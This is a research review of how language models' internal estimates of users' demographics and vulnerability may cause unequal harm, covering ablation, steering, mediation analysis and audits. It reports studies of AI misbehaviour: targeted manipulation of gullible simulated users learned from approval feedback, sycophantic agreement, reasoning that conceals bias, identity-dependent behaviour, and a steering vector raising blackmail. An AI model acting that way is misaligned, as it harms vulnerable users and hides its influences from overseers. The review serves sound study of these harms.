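The model's measured racial bias fell by a third, but it could still identify the race suggested by a name in about 93% of cases. This is good evidence that the bias and the ability to identify race rely partly on different features. The features behind the bias seemed to have little direct connection to race or gender. Those the researchers inspected responded to things like dates, technical terms and computer code.

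The same approach made the education results much worse. After ablation, the model gave almost every profession a bachelor's degree. For teachers, its choices went from 75% bachelor's and 25% master's to 100% bachelor's. Removing influential features may have left the model with only its most common answer.

The gains for race were also uneven. The bias score fell for engineers, developers and cashiers but rose for janitors and carpenters. When the model had to write the label before the word instead of after it, ablating features for race increased the bias and reduced accuracy on names. An edit that worked for only one word order is unlikely to work for every way people phrase a request to a chatbot.

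The gender result held up better on ordinary sentences. Shan and Mueller had the model work out whom a pronoun refers to in 240 sentences where the pronoun conflicts with the stereotype for an occupation. Ablation raised accuracy from 69.6% to 79.6% on these sentences, and slightly on the full set of 720.

None of these tasks involves a user. The model labelled names and professions in a list, and nobody measured whether it gave different advice to different people. The study suggests that a chatbot could keep its estimate of a user's gender and stop using it where it is irrelevant, but this has not yet been tested with users.

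### Oversized edits and side effects

The ablations by Yan and colleagues can reverse a signal, although the word "ablation" suggests only removing it. In the three-number example, the activations extend 2 units along the probe's direction. Ablation with α = 1 reduces this to 0. With α = 5, it subtracts 10 units and leaves −8, so the activations extend four times as far in the opposite direction. A change in the reply could then be due to the signal's reversal rather than its absence.

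With exact removal, the number of films linked to the targeted attribute fell significantly in only 3 of the 18 settings. At α = 5, the film lists also overlapped much less with the originals (39% to 59%, compared with 76% to 89% for exact removal). Even random directions altered the films' plots at that strength, although on Qwen3-8B they did not reproduce the fall in films linked to race. The model's score on a general knowledge test dropped by at most 2.8 points, which suggests that its abilities were largely preserved, but the test does not measure the quality of its recommendations.

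Holmov and colleagues tried edits up to about twice the typical length of the activations in Llama-3.1-8B and OLMo-3-7B. They reported the strength that flipped the most answers while making no more than 15% of the model's answers unusable. Edits this large may put a model into a state that no real conversation would produce. By contrast, the "desperate" vector that made Claude more likely to blackmail someone was 5% of the typical length.

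Copying activations from one conversation into another avoids this problem, because the change is as large as the one the cues produce. Yan and colleagues did this when they chose their layers, but they measured its effect only on the next word, not on the films. Copying activations would also transfer the topic along with any estimate of the user.

Even when an edit is small, side effects make it hard to tell what changed the reply. Chen and colleagues assumed that the chatbot represents each attribute independently, which they list as a limitation, and one of their steered replies gives reason to doubt it. When the education estimate was set to "some schooling", the chatbot explained supply and demand in terms of toys that kids want to buy. The researchers had defined that category as elementary or middle school, so some of the role-played users were probably children, and the education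 vector may also have lowered the chatbot's estimate of the user's age. GPT-4 found hardly any such overlaps between attributes when it checked the conversations, but an adult who left school early would not expect an answer about toys.

Shan and Mueller found a different side effect. Ablating influential features made the model's output less predictable to another language model, by about 30% on average and by 70.5% on the task of assigning genders to professions. They interpret this as a sign of less tidy formatting. An auditor who compared the quality of replies before and after such an edit could mistake general damage for the effect of a changed estimate.

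All these edits to demographic estimates were made in models with at most 13 billion parameters, and results varied even among models of similar size. Belief Self-Distillation flipped 78% of answers in Llama-3.1-8B but 44% in OLMo-3-7B, and ablation could separate gender from race in Mistral-7B but not race from age in Qwen3-8B. The steering experiments on Claude, a large commercial model, did not edit its estimate of the user.

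## Does the internal user model explain the unequal harm?

Some users get worse replies than others, but a model's internal estimate of its user may not be the cause. Researchers can change a reply by editing that estimate, but no published study appears to have edited it and measured harm to vulnerable users in the same experiment. Evidence suggests that the subject of a conversation affects advice more than the user's demographic group does, and some harm may not involve an estimate of the user at all.

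### Total, direct and mediated effects

In Jin and colleagues' causal graph, a user's text affects the reply both through what it asks and through the background the model infers. The total effect of a cue is the whole difference it makes to the reply. The mediated effect is the part that passes through the model's estimate of the user, and the direct effect is the rest, such as when typing errors make the model misread a question. The direct effect still passes through the model's other activations. *Why Do Large Language Models Generate Harmful Content?* (2026) applies the same idea inside a model, treating the prompt as the cause and components such as layers as possible mediators.

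In a hypothetical example, a chatbot gets 10% of a set of medical questions wrong, and 20% wrong when the same questions contain cues that the user has little schooling. Researchers then leave the cues in place but hold the chatbot's estimate of the user's education at its value for the questions without cues, and the error rate falls to 17%.

Let E(c, u) be the error rate. c is 1 if the text contains the cues and 0 if it doesn't. u is 1 if the model has the estimate of the user that the cues normally produce and 0 if it has the neutral estimate.

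total effect = E(1, 1) − E(0, 0) = 20% − 10% = 10 points

mediated effect = E(1, 1) − E(1, 0) = 20% − 17% = 3 points

direct effect = E(1, 0) − E(0, 0) = 17% − 10% = 7 points

So the estimate accounts for 3 of the 10 points. A developer who stopped it from influencing answers would spare these users 3 errors in every 100 questions, but they would still get 7 more errors than other people. To remove those, the developer would have to find out how else the cues lead to errors, for example by checking whether the model misunderstands the questions.

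A mediated effect can also be negative. If errors had risen to 23% when the researchers held the estimate at neutral, the estimate would have been protecting these users from errors, perhaps because the chatbot takes more care with people it classes as beginners.

### Why the split is not unique

The researchers could also have run the experiment the other way round, leaving the questions neutral and giving the chatbot the estimate that the cues normally produce. Suppose this raises errors from 10% to 11%. The mediated effect is now 1 point, and the direct effect is 20% − 11% = 9 points.

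The two results differ because the causes interact. The chatbot might, for example, give shorter answers to people it takes to have little schooling. A short answer to a clear question is usually still correct. If a question is garbled, a long answer might cover both possible readings, while a short one covers only one and is more often wrong. Two of the 10 points therefore arise only when the garbled wording and the low estimate occur together, and they cannot be attributed to either one alone. Both experiments are valid, and a careful study would report both.

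The calculation also assumes that researchers can hold the estimate fixed without changing anything else. If they change only part of the estimate, the mediated effect will probably look too small. If their edit also removes the topic of the conversation or damages the model's general ability, the result could be too large or too small.

In 2024, Jin and colleagues thought interpretability research could not find and edit the user background a model had inferred. They changed the wording of the prompts instead, which they call indirect intervention. In one test, GPT-4 rewrote 518 essay questions in African American English and in the style of someone learning English. Seven models wrote essays in response, and an automatic scorer graded them. The researchers report a disparity only for Alpaca, an early open model, but their results include differences that pass their stated threshold in six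 of the seven models. These differences do not consistently favour one style.

Rewriting a question in a different style measures the total effect of style. This equals the effect mediated by the model's inference about the user's background only if the model understands both versions equally well, which is doubtful for a question that begins "Do you agrees or disagrees". Jin and colleagues also point out that the background a rewrite suggests to researchers may differ from the one the model infers, in which case the test would underestimate the effect of the inference.

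### Does the model infer an attribute and adapt badly?

In the explanation that gives the user model the largest role, a chatbot infers that someone is, say, poor or uneducated and then gives them a worse answer. The best evidence comes from experiments that keep the question the same and change only the description of the user. In *Compounding Disadvantage*, the effect of a student's family income on the complexity of explanations ranged from 0.21 to 0.81 standard deviations. At the lower end of that range, GPT-4o-mini wrote at a school grade level of 11.11 for Indian students from high-income families and 10.68 for those from low-income families.

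*Who Do Language Models Think Is Competent?* (2026) also examines models' internal estimates of the user's expertise. It adds statements such as "I never attended college" to questions related to various professions and measures how the estimate changes. Steering that estimate changes the reading level of the reply. Telling the model the user's occupation generally reduces the differences between demographic groups, as we would expect if models use demographics to estimate expertise when they lack better information.

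However, both studies state the user's attribute explicitly, and models behave differently when they have to infer it. Neither result shows that a chatbot infers a person's schooling from an ordinary conversation and then gives them a less accurate or less safe answer.

Inaccurate inferences would also weaken the link between the user model and unequal outcomes. Suppose a chatbot makes 10 percentage points more errors with anyone it takes to be uneducated. It classifies 60% of people with little schooling this way, but also 50% of everyone else. The gap between the real groups is then

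10 × (0.60 − 0.50) = 1 point

The estimate causes a lot of harm in this example, but almost equally in both groups. A small gap between groups is therefore only weak evidence that a user model has little effect on individuals, although it does limit how much *unequal* harm the model can explain.

### Do topic and wording act directly?

A chatbot might also give different advice because of what people talk about and how they write, without inferring anything about who they are. In 2026, Neplenbroek and colleagues compared these influences in Llama 3.1 8B, Gemma 3 12B and Qwen3.6 27B. They added 50 questions from each of the five areas in Kearney and colleagues' audit to the end of real conversations and recorded the models' answers.

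Many differences between demographic groups were statistically significant but small. Where salary advice differed significantly, the gap between the two groups furthest apart averaged $342 and never exceeded $883. In the other areas, the average gap ranged from 0.66 percentage points for legal questions to 2.22 for government benefits, so the groups furthest apart got different answers to at most about two questions in 50. Groups defined by education and English proficiency were among those whose answers differed least, although they seemed most disadvantaged in experiments with biographies.

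Individual conversations produced much larger differences, up to $20,000 in salary and 50 percentage points in the other areas. Those figures are maximums, so comparing them with an average gap between groups exaggerates the contrast. For a fairer comparison, the table shows the average difference between the salaries Gemma recommended to the two PRISM users in a pair.

| | Same demographic group | Different groups |
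|---|---|---|
| Same topic | $1,483 | $1,508 |
| Different topics | $1,677 | $1,681 |

Two people from the same group who discuss the same topic get recommendations almost $1,500 apart. A change of topic adds $173 to $194 to that difference, while a change of group adds $4 to $25. Topic matters more than group, but most of the variation must come from other features of the conversations.

The researchers looked for the features that matter using a form of regression that shrinks the weights of weak predictors towards zero. Its inputs were the users' demographics, the conversation topic and many measures of language, such as emotion, politeness and readability. Topic was generally the best predictor for all three models. The regression explained 77.5% of the variation in Llama's salary advice between conversations on the Community Alignment Dataset.

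Some of the effects are hard to justify. The models were more likely to advise users to see a doctor if they had discussed pets than if they had asked for creative writing. People in Europe and the Americas talk about pets more often, which helps explain why the models give them this advice more often for the same symptoms. Younger users get slightly lower salary recommendations, partly because they talk more about looking for work. A group can therefore get different advice because of what its members tend to talk about, even if the model never identifies the group.

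The researchers ran the regressions with and without topic to check how much it acts as a proxy for demographics. Including topic reduced the weight of the demographic features by a median of only 15.1%, averaged across settings. This appears to leave about 85% of the demographic influence for the user model to explain.

Several facts weigh against reading the figure that way. The regressions without topic still included counts of words associated with particular subjects, so they already accounted for some of the influence of topic. The topic labels for PRISM were coarse, sorting about 70% of the conversations into 22 clusters and putting the rest in a single leftover category, so demographics could still have predicted differences in subject within a cluster. The demographic weights were also small to begin with. The remaining 85% is the influence the topic labels could not account for,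 and some of it may come from differences in style or in narrower interests.

The regressions can't rule out a user model either, because the topic of a conversation is also a cue to the user's attributes. To test whether Llama recommends higher salaries after conversations about luxury travel because of its estimate of the user's income, researchers would have to hold that estimate at neutral while keeping the conversation the same. Neplenbroek and colleagues told the models not to base their advice on any characteristics of the user, but this helped only with political questions. That result fits a direct effect of topic, though the models may have failed to follow the instruction.

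A user's wording could affect a model's answers directly because of how the model was trained. *Reflections and New Directions for Human-Centered Large Language Models* (2026) attributes poorer service for speakers of non-standard English largely to training data that over-represent native speakers from wealthy Western countries. A model that has seen little of a dialect may understand it less well. This would explain why OLMo-2 changed its answers when users wrote in African American English, even though it never identified them as Black when asked.

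Poor understanding of dialect can't explain the results of the biography experiments, because every user's question had the same wording. How a person writes may directly affect the response when it is the only sign of their background, while the model's estimate of the user may explain the harm when they state their background.

### Does the model fail to recognise vulnerability?

The explanations so far concern models that react to something about the user, but a model might also do harm by failing to react. For example, a chatbot might answer a person who hints at suicide as it would answer anyone else. A mediation analysis would then find no effect passing through the user model, even though the missing estimate of the person's risk could be the whole problem. Researchers can test this by giving the model the missing information and checking whether the reply improves.

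Li, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *Can Large Language Models Identify Implicit Suicidal Ideation?*, did something similar. They used a language model to write messages that hint at suicidal thoughts without stating them, for example by describing detachment from life's pleasures. They kept the 1,308 messages that two human annotators agreed contained suicidal ideation. Eight models replied to each message, once with a generic instruction and once with a warning about the user.

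GPT-4 scored the replies out of 100, and any reply below 60 counted as harmful. It also classified a reply as suitable if it offered more than general reassurance and encouraged the person to seek professional or social support, without making them feel worse or more dependent on AI. Each cell of the table gives the figure without the warning, then the figure with it.

| Model | Harmful replies | Suitable replies |
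|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 20.3% → 10.5% | 39.8% → 35.0% |
| Llama-3.1-70B | 13.6% → 6.1% | 35.8% → 25.4% |
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | 10.0% → 10.1% | 48.9% → 36.9% |
| GPT-4o mini | 7.8% → 2.0% | 58.5% → 62.8% |
| Mistral-7B | 4.8% → 3.2% | 52.2% → 48.0% |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | 1.7% → 0.5% | 85.7% → 87.9% |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 1.4% → 0.5% | 60.8% → 34.3% |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Llama-70B | 1.2% → 0.7% | 64.1% → 53.9% |

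Harmful replies became rarer in seven of the eight models, which supports the idea that the models had missed something. But suitable replies also became rarer in six of the eight. The drop was largest for DeepSeek-R1, which without a warning had been one of the models that gave the fewest harmful replies.

The warning's wording may explain this result. It described the user as "expressing existential concerns about purpose, belonging, and meaning" and never mentioned suicide. A model could reasonably have interpreted this as a wish to discuss philosophy, which would make suggesting a therapist seem out of place. The warning also included an instruction to respond carefully, which alone could have prevented some harmful replies. The experiment therefore doesn't show how the models would have responded to a warning that the user was suicidal.

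More explicit information doesn't guarantee a good reply either. When Goel and colleagues labelled the signs of risk in suicidal posts, faults became more common in several models' replies. Some models may recognise danger but lack a good way of responding to it. Neither experiment measured whether the models' activations represented the risk before the researchers pointed it out, so we can't tell how often poor replies come from failing to recognise the danger and how often from failing to act on it.

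### Does training on approval teach models to exploit some users?

Training on people's ratings rewards whatever people like, and some people like replies that are bad for them. Williams, Carroll and colleagues (2024) studied this problem in *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*. They repeatedly had Llama-3-8B-Instruct talk to simulated users, collected the equivalent of a thumbs up or thumbs down, and trained the model to produce more of the replies that users approved.

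In one setting, simulated users told a chatbot therapist about an urge to do something harmful, such as taking drugs. When every user approved of encouragement, the model learned within a few rounds of training to encourage them. In a second version, most users approved of sound advice and only a small group approved of encouragement. Even when that group was 2% of users, the model learned to encourage the users in it and continued to treat the others appropriately.

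The model could tell the users apart by their background descriptions, which suggested that the susceptible users were gullible or too dependent on the chatbot and that the others were independent. Unlike the audits, this experiment shows how unequal harm can arise. The developer would not have to intend it, and the people who most need good advice would get the worst advice. The trained models often scored no worse than the original on standard tests for flattery and toxic language.

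The study doesn't show that commercial chatbots treat people this way. Williams and colleagues designed the feedback themselves and described susceptible users in ways that made them unusually easy to spot. They argue that their results matter as long as a small fraction of real users reward harmful replies, which is plausible. But they also compare the learned behaviour to a backdoor, in which certain cues trigger a hidden response. The model may have done little more than link descriptions of gullible people to encouraging replies, without forming a general estimate of vulnerability, and nobody examined its activations to check.

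Training on approval can also make a model agree with everyone. *When Truth Is Overridden* (Wang, Li and colleagues, 2025) tested seven open models with about 7 billion parameters on multiple-choice questions after the user had endorsed a wrong answer. On average, the models chose the user's answer 63.7% of the time. Agreement was 13.6% higher on average when users gave their own opinion than when the prompt attributed it to someone else. Whether the user claimed to be a beginner or an expert made little difference, changing agreement by at most 4.4% in any one model.

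Chen, Ying and colleagues (2026), in *Tracing Mechanisms of Sycophantic Agreement in Language Models*, traced how an opinion changes the answer in Llama-3.1-8B, Mistral-7B and Gemma-2-9B. They selected science questions that a model answered correctly until the user suggested a wrong answer. They then copied activations from the run without the opinion into the run with it, and measured how much of the original answer came back:

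share restored = (D_patched − D_opinion) / (D_plain − D_opinion)

D is the model's preference for its original answer over the user's, measured in logits. Suppose D is 4 without the user's opinion and −2 with it, and rises from −2 to 1 when the researchers copy one layer's activations from the run without the opinion into the run with it. The share restored is then (1 + 2) / (4 + 2) = 0.5, so that layer's activations account for half of the opinion's effect.

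In Llama, the opinion began to affect the activations at the end of the prompt around layer 12, but the model selected its answer only from layer 17. A few attention heads in the earlier layers carried the opinion. Ablating them removed most of the agreement and barely reduced accuracy on questions without an opinion. The signal was spread over more heads in the other two models. As a control, swapping the letters of two answers without giving an opinion also changed the model's output but had little effect in the early heads, so those heads were not simply selecting an answer.

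This is a good example of mediation analysis inside a language model, but the mediator is the answer the user prefers, not the user's education, age or state of mind. Agreeing with users' preferred answers could still harm some groups more than others, even if the chatbot applies the same rule to everyone. If people with less schooling more often suggest wrong answers, a chatbot that agrees with everyone will confirm more of their mistakes.

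A test by Jin and colleagues suggests that a user's stated opinion may also affect answers to other questions. In their example, a user who believes that the Earth is flat asks whether vaccination causes autism. Seven of eight models answered less accurately when the user stated a false belief than when the user stated a true one. The drop was 7 to 9.5 percentage points in six of them, including GPT-4. The models may infer what kind of person would hold the false belief and tailor their answers accordingly, or they may simply have learned that false statements tend to appear together in text.

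Wang and colleagues conclude that users' expertise doesn't affect whether models agree with them because models don't represent expertise. In the last layer of Llama 3.1 8B, they found nearly the same activations for beginners, intermediates and experts, with cosine similarities of 0.90 to 0.997, where 1 means the same direction. This evidence is too weak to support their conclusion, because the last layer mainly reflects the answer the model is about to give, which was similar at every level of expertise. The researchers also reduced the activations to their main directions of variation before comparing them, which can discard smaller but consistent differences. *Who Do Language Models Think Is Competent?* finds that steering an internal estimate of expertise changes how simply a model writes. A model's estimate of a user's expertise might therefore affect how it explains something but not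 whether it contradicts the user.

### Does the same reply hurt some people more?

If two people get the same reply and only one is harmed, the user model did not cause the difference by changing the reply. In *Technological folie à deux*, Dohnány, Kurth-Nelson and colleagues (2026) explain why this might happen in mental illness. The title refers to a psychiatric condition in which two people share and reinforce a delusion. They argue that a chatbot's tendency to agree and a user's tendency to seek confirmation can strengthen each other over a long conversation.

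Some people would be at greater risk in such a loop. People with psychosis often form confident beliefs on little evidence, so one agreeable reply may persuade them more than it would others. People with psychiatric diagnoses are also more often isolated, and may have nobody else to check an idea with. A companion that never rejects its user may especially appeal to someone with social anxiety, and can make it easier for them to avoid other people.

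The researchers simulated the loop with GPT-4o-mini playing both the user and the chatbot. In each of 300 conversations, the user began by wondering whether colleagues had deliberately left them out of lunch. The user had one of five levels or kinds of paranoia, and the chatbot had one of six personas, some of which encouraged suspicion. Another copy of the model rated each message for paranoia on a scale from 1 to 10.

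In the 2025 preprint by Dohnány and colleagues, the user's paranoia predicted the chatbot's in the next message with a coefficient of 0.524, and the chatbot's predicted the user's with a coefficient of 0.365. So if a user's message is one point more paranoid, the chatbot's response makes the user's next message about 0.19 points more paranoid (0.524 × 0.365), in addition to any paranoia that persists by itself. The analysis controlled for the pairing of user and persona, so the result isn't just due to suspicious users being matched with suspicious chatbots.

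The simulation shows how a chatbot can adapt to a suspicious user, but not how this affects a person, because a language model playing a paranoid employee has no illness that could get worse. The researchers acknowledge this and describe many aspects of their account as speculative in the preprint. Two of the researchers are clinicians who have seen similar patterns in patients with emerging psychosis or mania. They also cite studies that link heavy chatbot use to loneliness and dependence, mainly among the most isolated participants. But loneliness may itself lead people to use chatbots more, so these studies can't establish which causes which.

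This explanation becomes harder to separate from the others over several messages. A first reply might be the same for everyone, but if it frightens one user, that user's next message will contain new cues and the chatbot's next reply may change. A user model could contribute at that point, though the chatbot may only be continuing in the same tone.

### Has anyone tested the whole chain?

No study described here measures harm to vulnerable users and also changes the model's estimate of them. The table lists those that come closest.

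| Study | What it measured in the replies | What it changed |
|---|---|---|
| *Who Do Language Models Think Is Competent?* | Reading level | The internal estimate of expertise |
| Chen and colleagues' dashboard study | Fit with a demographic group, plus a few examples of worse answers | The internal estimates of four attributes |
| *Risk and Refusal* | Faults in replies to suicidal users | The internal direction for refusal |
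| Li, Yang and colleagues | Harmful and suitable replies to suicidal users | The instructions, by adding a warning |
| Williams and colleagues | Harmful encouragement of susceptible users | The training feedback |

A lower reading level isn't necessarily a harm. The intervention in *Risk and Refusal* targets the decision to refuse, not an estimate of the user's state.

Researchers already have most of the tools for the missing experiment, and several work on the same model, Llama 3.1 8B. Neplenbroek and colleagues measured differences in its advice after real conversations, and Holmov and colleagues built a method for changing its internal representation of the user. Combining the two would still be difficult because the edits have side effects and the differences are small. The average gap in advice about government benefits was 2.22 percentage points. If 30% of that gap passed through the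 user model, as in the invented example, researchers would need to detect an effect of about two thirds of a percentage point.

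## What does internal evidence add to a behavioural audit?

A behavioural audit can show that a chatbot gives some users worse replies, but it often can't show why. Some researchers think overseers can manage without knowing the cause, as public health officials often have. Looking inside a model is most useful when different faults would produce the same replies but need different remedies.

### The case for studying only outcomes

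Tempest-Walters (2025), in *AI Epidemiology*, argues that people who oversee AI should work like epidemiologists, who look for patterns of disease in populations. In 1950, Richard Doll and Austin Bradford Hill compared 709 lung cancer patients with a control group, and the next year they began a study that followed 34,439 male British doctors for five decades. These and other studies found that smokers were nine to thirty times as likely to get lung cancer, and that heavier smokers were at higher risk. The United States required warning labels on cigarette packets in 1965 and passed a ban on television and radio advertising in 1970. Scientists did not identify a way that tobacco smoke damages DNA until 1976, and many people would have died if action had waited for that discovery.

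Tempest-Walters thinks explanations of large AI models are at a similarly early stage. A model spreads information over many components, and when researchers ablate one, others may compensate, which hides the ablated component's function. Researchers also have to repeat an analysis of activations for every new model, while auditors can ask any model the same questions.

According to *Towards Auditing AI Systems in the Wild* (2026), external researchers often have to rely on sending messages to a finished system, while a company's own staff may have full access. The paper also says that competition is making companies more secretive. *Audits Need Access, Data, and Compute. But How Much?* (2026) adds that people debating access overlook data and computing power, which let auditors test more widely and reach firmer conclusions. An auditor who can't read activations may therefore still gain a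 lot from having more of both.

An auditor can send a chatbot the same question thousands of times and change only one cue, whereas Doll and Hill could not assign people to smoke. Behavioural evidence about a chatbot can therefore be stronger than the early evidence about tobacco.

Some harms can be detected only by studying what happens to people. *The Epidemiology of Artificial Intelligence* (2026) argues that existing experiments are poorly suited to detecting slow effects on whole populations. *Delusions and Harms Associated with AI Chatbot Use* (2026) analyses 185 reports of harm associated with chatbot use, and in almost half of them the chatbot had reportedly endorsed a delusion. Probing the model's internal representations could not have shown that these people came to harm. But people volunteered these reports after the events, so the reports can't establish that chatbots caused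 the harm or how common it is.

### Knowing the kind of cause

Pellagra, another of Tempest-Walters's examples, is a closer analogy for chatbots than smoking is. The disease killed at least 100,000 Americans between 1907 and 1940 and was widely thought to be infectious. In 1914, Joseph Goldberger noticed that it was linked to diet, and better food then eliminated it from orphanages in Mississippi. Scientists didn't identify the missing nutrient, niacin, until 1937.

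Goldberger didn't need to know about niacin, but he did need to know that diet rather than infection caused pellagra, because isolating patients would not have cured them. Someone trying to fix a chatbot likewise needs to know what kind of fault it has, even if they can't trace every step of its computation. With smoking, the remedy followed directly from the statistics because people could stop smoking. Users can't stop being old or poor, so the developer has to change the chatbot.

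Tempest-Walters partly agrees. Later researchers used Goldberger's findings to decide where to look, and records of AI failures could guide research on activations in the same way.

The specific system Tempest-Walters proposes would do less for vulnerable users. It would record the recommendations an AI gives to professionals, such as doctors and loan officers, and whether the professionals follow them. It would warn a professional when others had usually rejected similar recommendations. A person who asks a chatbot for advice at home has no such expert to overrule it. The system could also treat a prejudice that professionals share as good judgement. Tempest-Walters hopes to prevent this by tracking what happens after each decision. In the only test so far, one eye specialist checked a simulated version on three cases and agreed with 17 of 18 entries. This suggests that software can record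 such consultations, but not that recording them prevents harm.

### Telling apart causes that look the same

*White-Box Sensitivity Auditing with Steering Vectors* (2026) explains why changing the input is sometimes not enough to audit a model. To check whether a hiring model rejects applicants without a required PhD, testers can change the degree. Gender is harder to test this way because a model may infer it from many details at once.

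A study of hiring shows how internal evidence can help. Karvonen and Marks (2025), in *Robustly Improving LLM Fairness in Realistic Settings via Interpretability*, had models decide which job candidates to interview. In one test, the only sign of a candidate's race was membership of a college's alumni network. The models favoured candidates from historically Black colleges, but colleges also differ in prestige and location, so these decisions alone could not show that the models were responding to race.

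The researchers had found directions for race and gender using a separate set of artificial texts. When they neutralized these directions in four open-weight models with 12 to 27 billion parameters, most of the college effect disappeared. This is good evidence that the models had inferred race from the college.

Instead of removing a direction completely, they moved the activations to a neutral point halfway between the two groups:

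x′ = x − (x · u − b)u

Here x stands for the activations, u is the direction, scaled to a length of 1, and b is the midpoint between the two groups' averages along it. In the earlier three-number example, the activations (2, −1, 1) extend 2 units along the direction (0.6, 0, 0.8). If one group averaged 3 units and the other −1, the midpoint would be 1, so the edit would subtract 1 unit along the direction and leave (1.4, −1, 0.2). Full removal would leave a value of 0, which is closer to the second group's average than to the first's. In early trials, full removal left the Gemma-3 models unable to give valid answers.

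Internal evidence might also help predict which untested users are at risk. Suppose auditors have shown that a chatbot answers less accurately whenever its estimate of a user's education is low. They could then use a probe to read that estimate in conversations from a group they had not tested, such as deaf users whose first language is a sign language. If the estimates were low, the auditors would have a reason to test that group next. With replies alone, they would have to score a large sample from every group, including small groups whose results would be hidden in an average.

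This advantage is still mostly theoretical. Karvonen and Marks come closest to demonstrating it, because directions learned from one set of texts also worked on real résumés and on college names. But they studied job candidates rather than chatbot users.

### Influences that models do not mention

Many recent models write out their reasoning before they answer, but this reasoning can omit a bias that affected the answer. Karvonen and Marks examined 63 résumés for which Claude 4 Sonnet changed its decision when the candidate's apparent race or gender changed. Its reasoning never mentioned either attribute. *How the Audit Rule Shapes Faithful Factor Explanations in LLMs* (2026) gives an example from DeepSeek-V4-Pro, whose answer to a question about who was good at maths depended partly on gender. When asked what had influenced the answer, the model rated the importance of gender as zero.

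The largest study of the problem, *User awareness in frontier models* (Zhong, Raghunathan and colleagues, 2026), suggests that auditors don't have to read activations. It tested whether models treat people differently when they recognize them. The researchers gave Claude 280 user identities, divided equally into four groups: well-known people in AI, invented people with the same employers, celebrities from other fields, and ordinary Americans. Claude saw the user's name, email address and occupation in the background information that Anthropic's programming tool provides.

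For each identity, Claude received about 100 items in each of four tasks. It predicted its own behaviour in moral dilemmas, estimated its chance of solving hard problems, graded replies, and answered requests that might be harmful. None of these tasks depended on who was asking. The researchers used Claude Sonnet 4.6 for grading and Claude Sonnet 5 for the rest.

When the user appeared to be a well-known AI figure, Claude was on average 1.4 percentage points less confident that it would act as it had said and 1.5 points less confident that it could solve a problem. It also gave grades 0.11 points lower out of 10. These averages are small, but the effects were much larger for some individuals. When the user appeared to be Amanda Askell, who leads the training of Claude's character, Claude's confidence that it would act as it had said fell by 5 points, and it was 7.3 points less likely to treat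 borderline requests with suspicion. For the linguist Emily Bender, that likelihood rose by 14 points.

The researchers then used another model to search Claude's reasoning, concentrating on the identities with the largest and smallest shifts. It found that the reasoning mentioned who the user was in 118 of 14,066 trials (0.84%). The true rate may be higher because Anthropic provides only summaries of this reasoning, and trials without any reasoning counted as not mentioning the user. In a comparison of 24 models from several companies, Gemini 3.5 Flash mentioned the user in 63% of its reasoning, while the newest GPT and Claude models did so in under 3%.

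Auditors can't rely on a model's written reasoning to reveal what influenced its answers. But Zhong and colleagues found these effects without reading any activations, by changing the user, keeping the task the same and comparing the answers.

Behavioural tests can even examine a possible mechanism. With Claude's reasoning turned off, the effect of naming a well-known AI figure in the background information on Claude's confidence about its own behaviour kept 80% to 83% of its size, so reasoning accounted for at most about a fifth of it. When the background information instead said that an unknown person tested AI systems for misbehaviour, only 45% of the effect remained. Reasoning therefore seems to matter more when a job is stated than when a name is recognized.

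Their method has limits that activations might help to overcome. It can't show why Claude reacts to particular people, and it revealed effects only for the identities the researchers thought to try. The results also did not transfer well between models. In GLM-5.2, the writer Eliezer Yudkowsky had the largest effect, and Askell ranked 45th. An internal measure that predicted these rankings would save a lot of testing, but nobody has shown that one exists. Because the study looked at prominent people, it also provides little evidence about vulnerable users.

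### Matching the remedy to the cause

Suppose three chatbots each give harmful advice about loans to 20% of low-income users and 10% of everyone else. The first infers that a user is poor and gives a simplified answer that leaves out the interest. The second uses no estimate of income, but recommends the loan with the lowest monthly payment because the user has been asking about bargains. The third gives everyone similar advice, regardless of whether they can afford the repayments. An audit of the failure rates would give the same result for all three.

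The table shows how often each might fail its low-income users in two further tests.

| Fault | No change | Income estimate held at neutral | Income and debts stated in the question |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stereotyped reply | 20% | 10% | 20% |
| Effect of topic | 20% | 20% | 20% |
| Missed risk | 20% | 20% | 10% |

The developer of the stereotyping chatbot should weaken the link between its estimate of income and its replies. Better recognition of poverty would only make it stereotype more people. The chatbot that misses the risk needs a stronger link, since removing its estimate of income would make it even less likely to detect that a user can't afford a loan.

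Neither remedy would reduce the effect of topic. The developer would have to train the model to disregard irrelevant parts of the conversation, or have it answer important questions without the earlier messages. Neplenbroek and colleagues found that topic predicts models' advice better than demographic group does, so the effect of topic may be the most common of the three problems in ordinary advice.

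Only the test in the middle column requires access to activations. Anyone can add facts to a question, so an outside auditor can often detect a missed risk. An outside auditor could also try to override the model's estimate by having the user claim a high income, but models often react differently to a stated attribute than to an inferred one.

Better recognition may not be enough to fix a missed risk. In *Safe for Whom?*, Kempermann, Raveenthiran and colleagues (2025) collected answers to health and finance questions from GPT-5, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 2.5 Pro. Another model rated the safety of each answer from 1 to 7, with or without a user description written by people with professional experience in these fields. For the most vulnerable users, answers scored about 5 ("safe") without the description and about 3 ("somewhat unsafe") with it.

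The researchers then added up to five facts about the user to each question. They tried the facts that users said they would be most likely to mention, and those that professionals considered most relevant to safety. Neither set fully closed the gap. The exact scores are uncertain because the researchers did not formally check the rating model against human experts. Still, the result suggests that a chatbot also has to learn how to use information about risk.

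Harm with other causes needs different remedies. If training on approval has taught a model to encourage gullible users, the developer has to change what the training rewards. If the same reply harms one person but not another, the model may need to tailor its replies more closely to each user, even though its estimate of the user did not cause the harm.

### Letting users correct the estimate

Another possible remedy is to give users control. Chen and colleagues built TalkTuner, a dashboard for LLaMa2Chat-13B that showed the probes' four readings next to the conversation, each with a confidence percentage. Users could fix an attribute at a different value, and the chatbot would rewrite its reply.

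The 19 participants, 11 women and 8 men, asked for advice on a party outfit, a travel itinerary and an exercise plan. They used an ordinary chatbot for one task, could see the readings for another, and could also change the readings for the third.

Participants rated their wish to see the dashboard's readings at 6.11 out of 7 and their wish to use its controls at 6.00. They were significantly more willing to use the chatbot with the dashboard than the ordinary one. Nearly half noticed biased replies, some of a kind the researchers had not anticipated. Ten linked their trust in the chatbot to the accuracy of the readings, and stereotyped replies often reduced that trust.

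All 19 participants had university degrees, and nine had doctorates. The study therefore provides little evidence about people with little schooling, who are among those most likely to get worse answers. The researchers did not ask about socioeconomic status, so they could not check that interpretation. They also did not measure whether correcting an estimate made the advice more accurate or safer.

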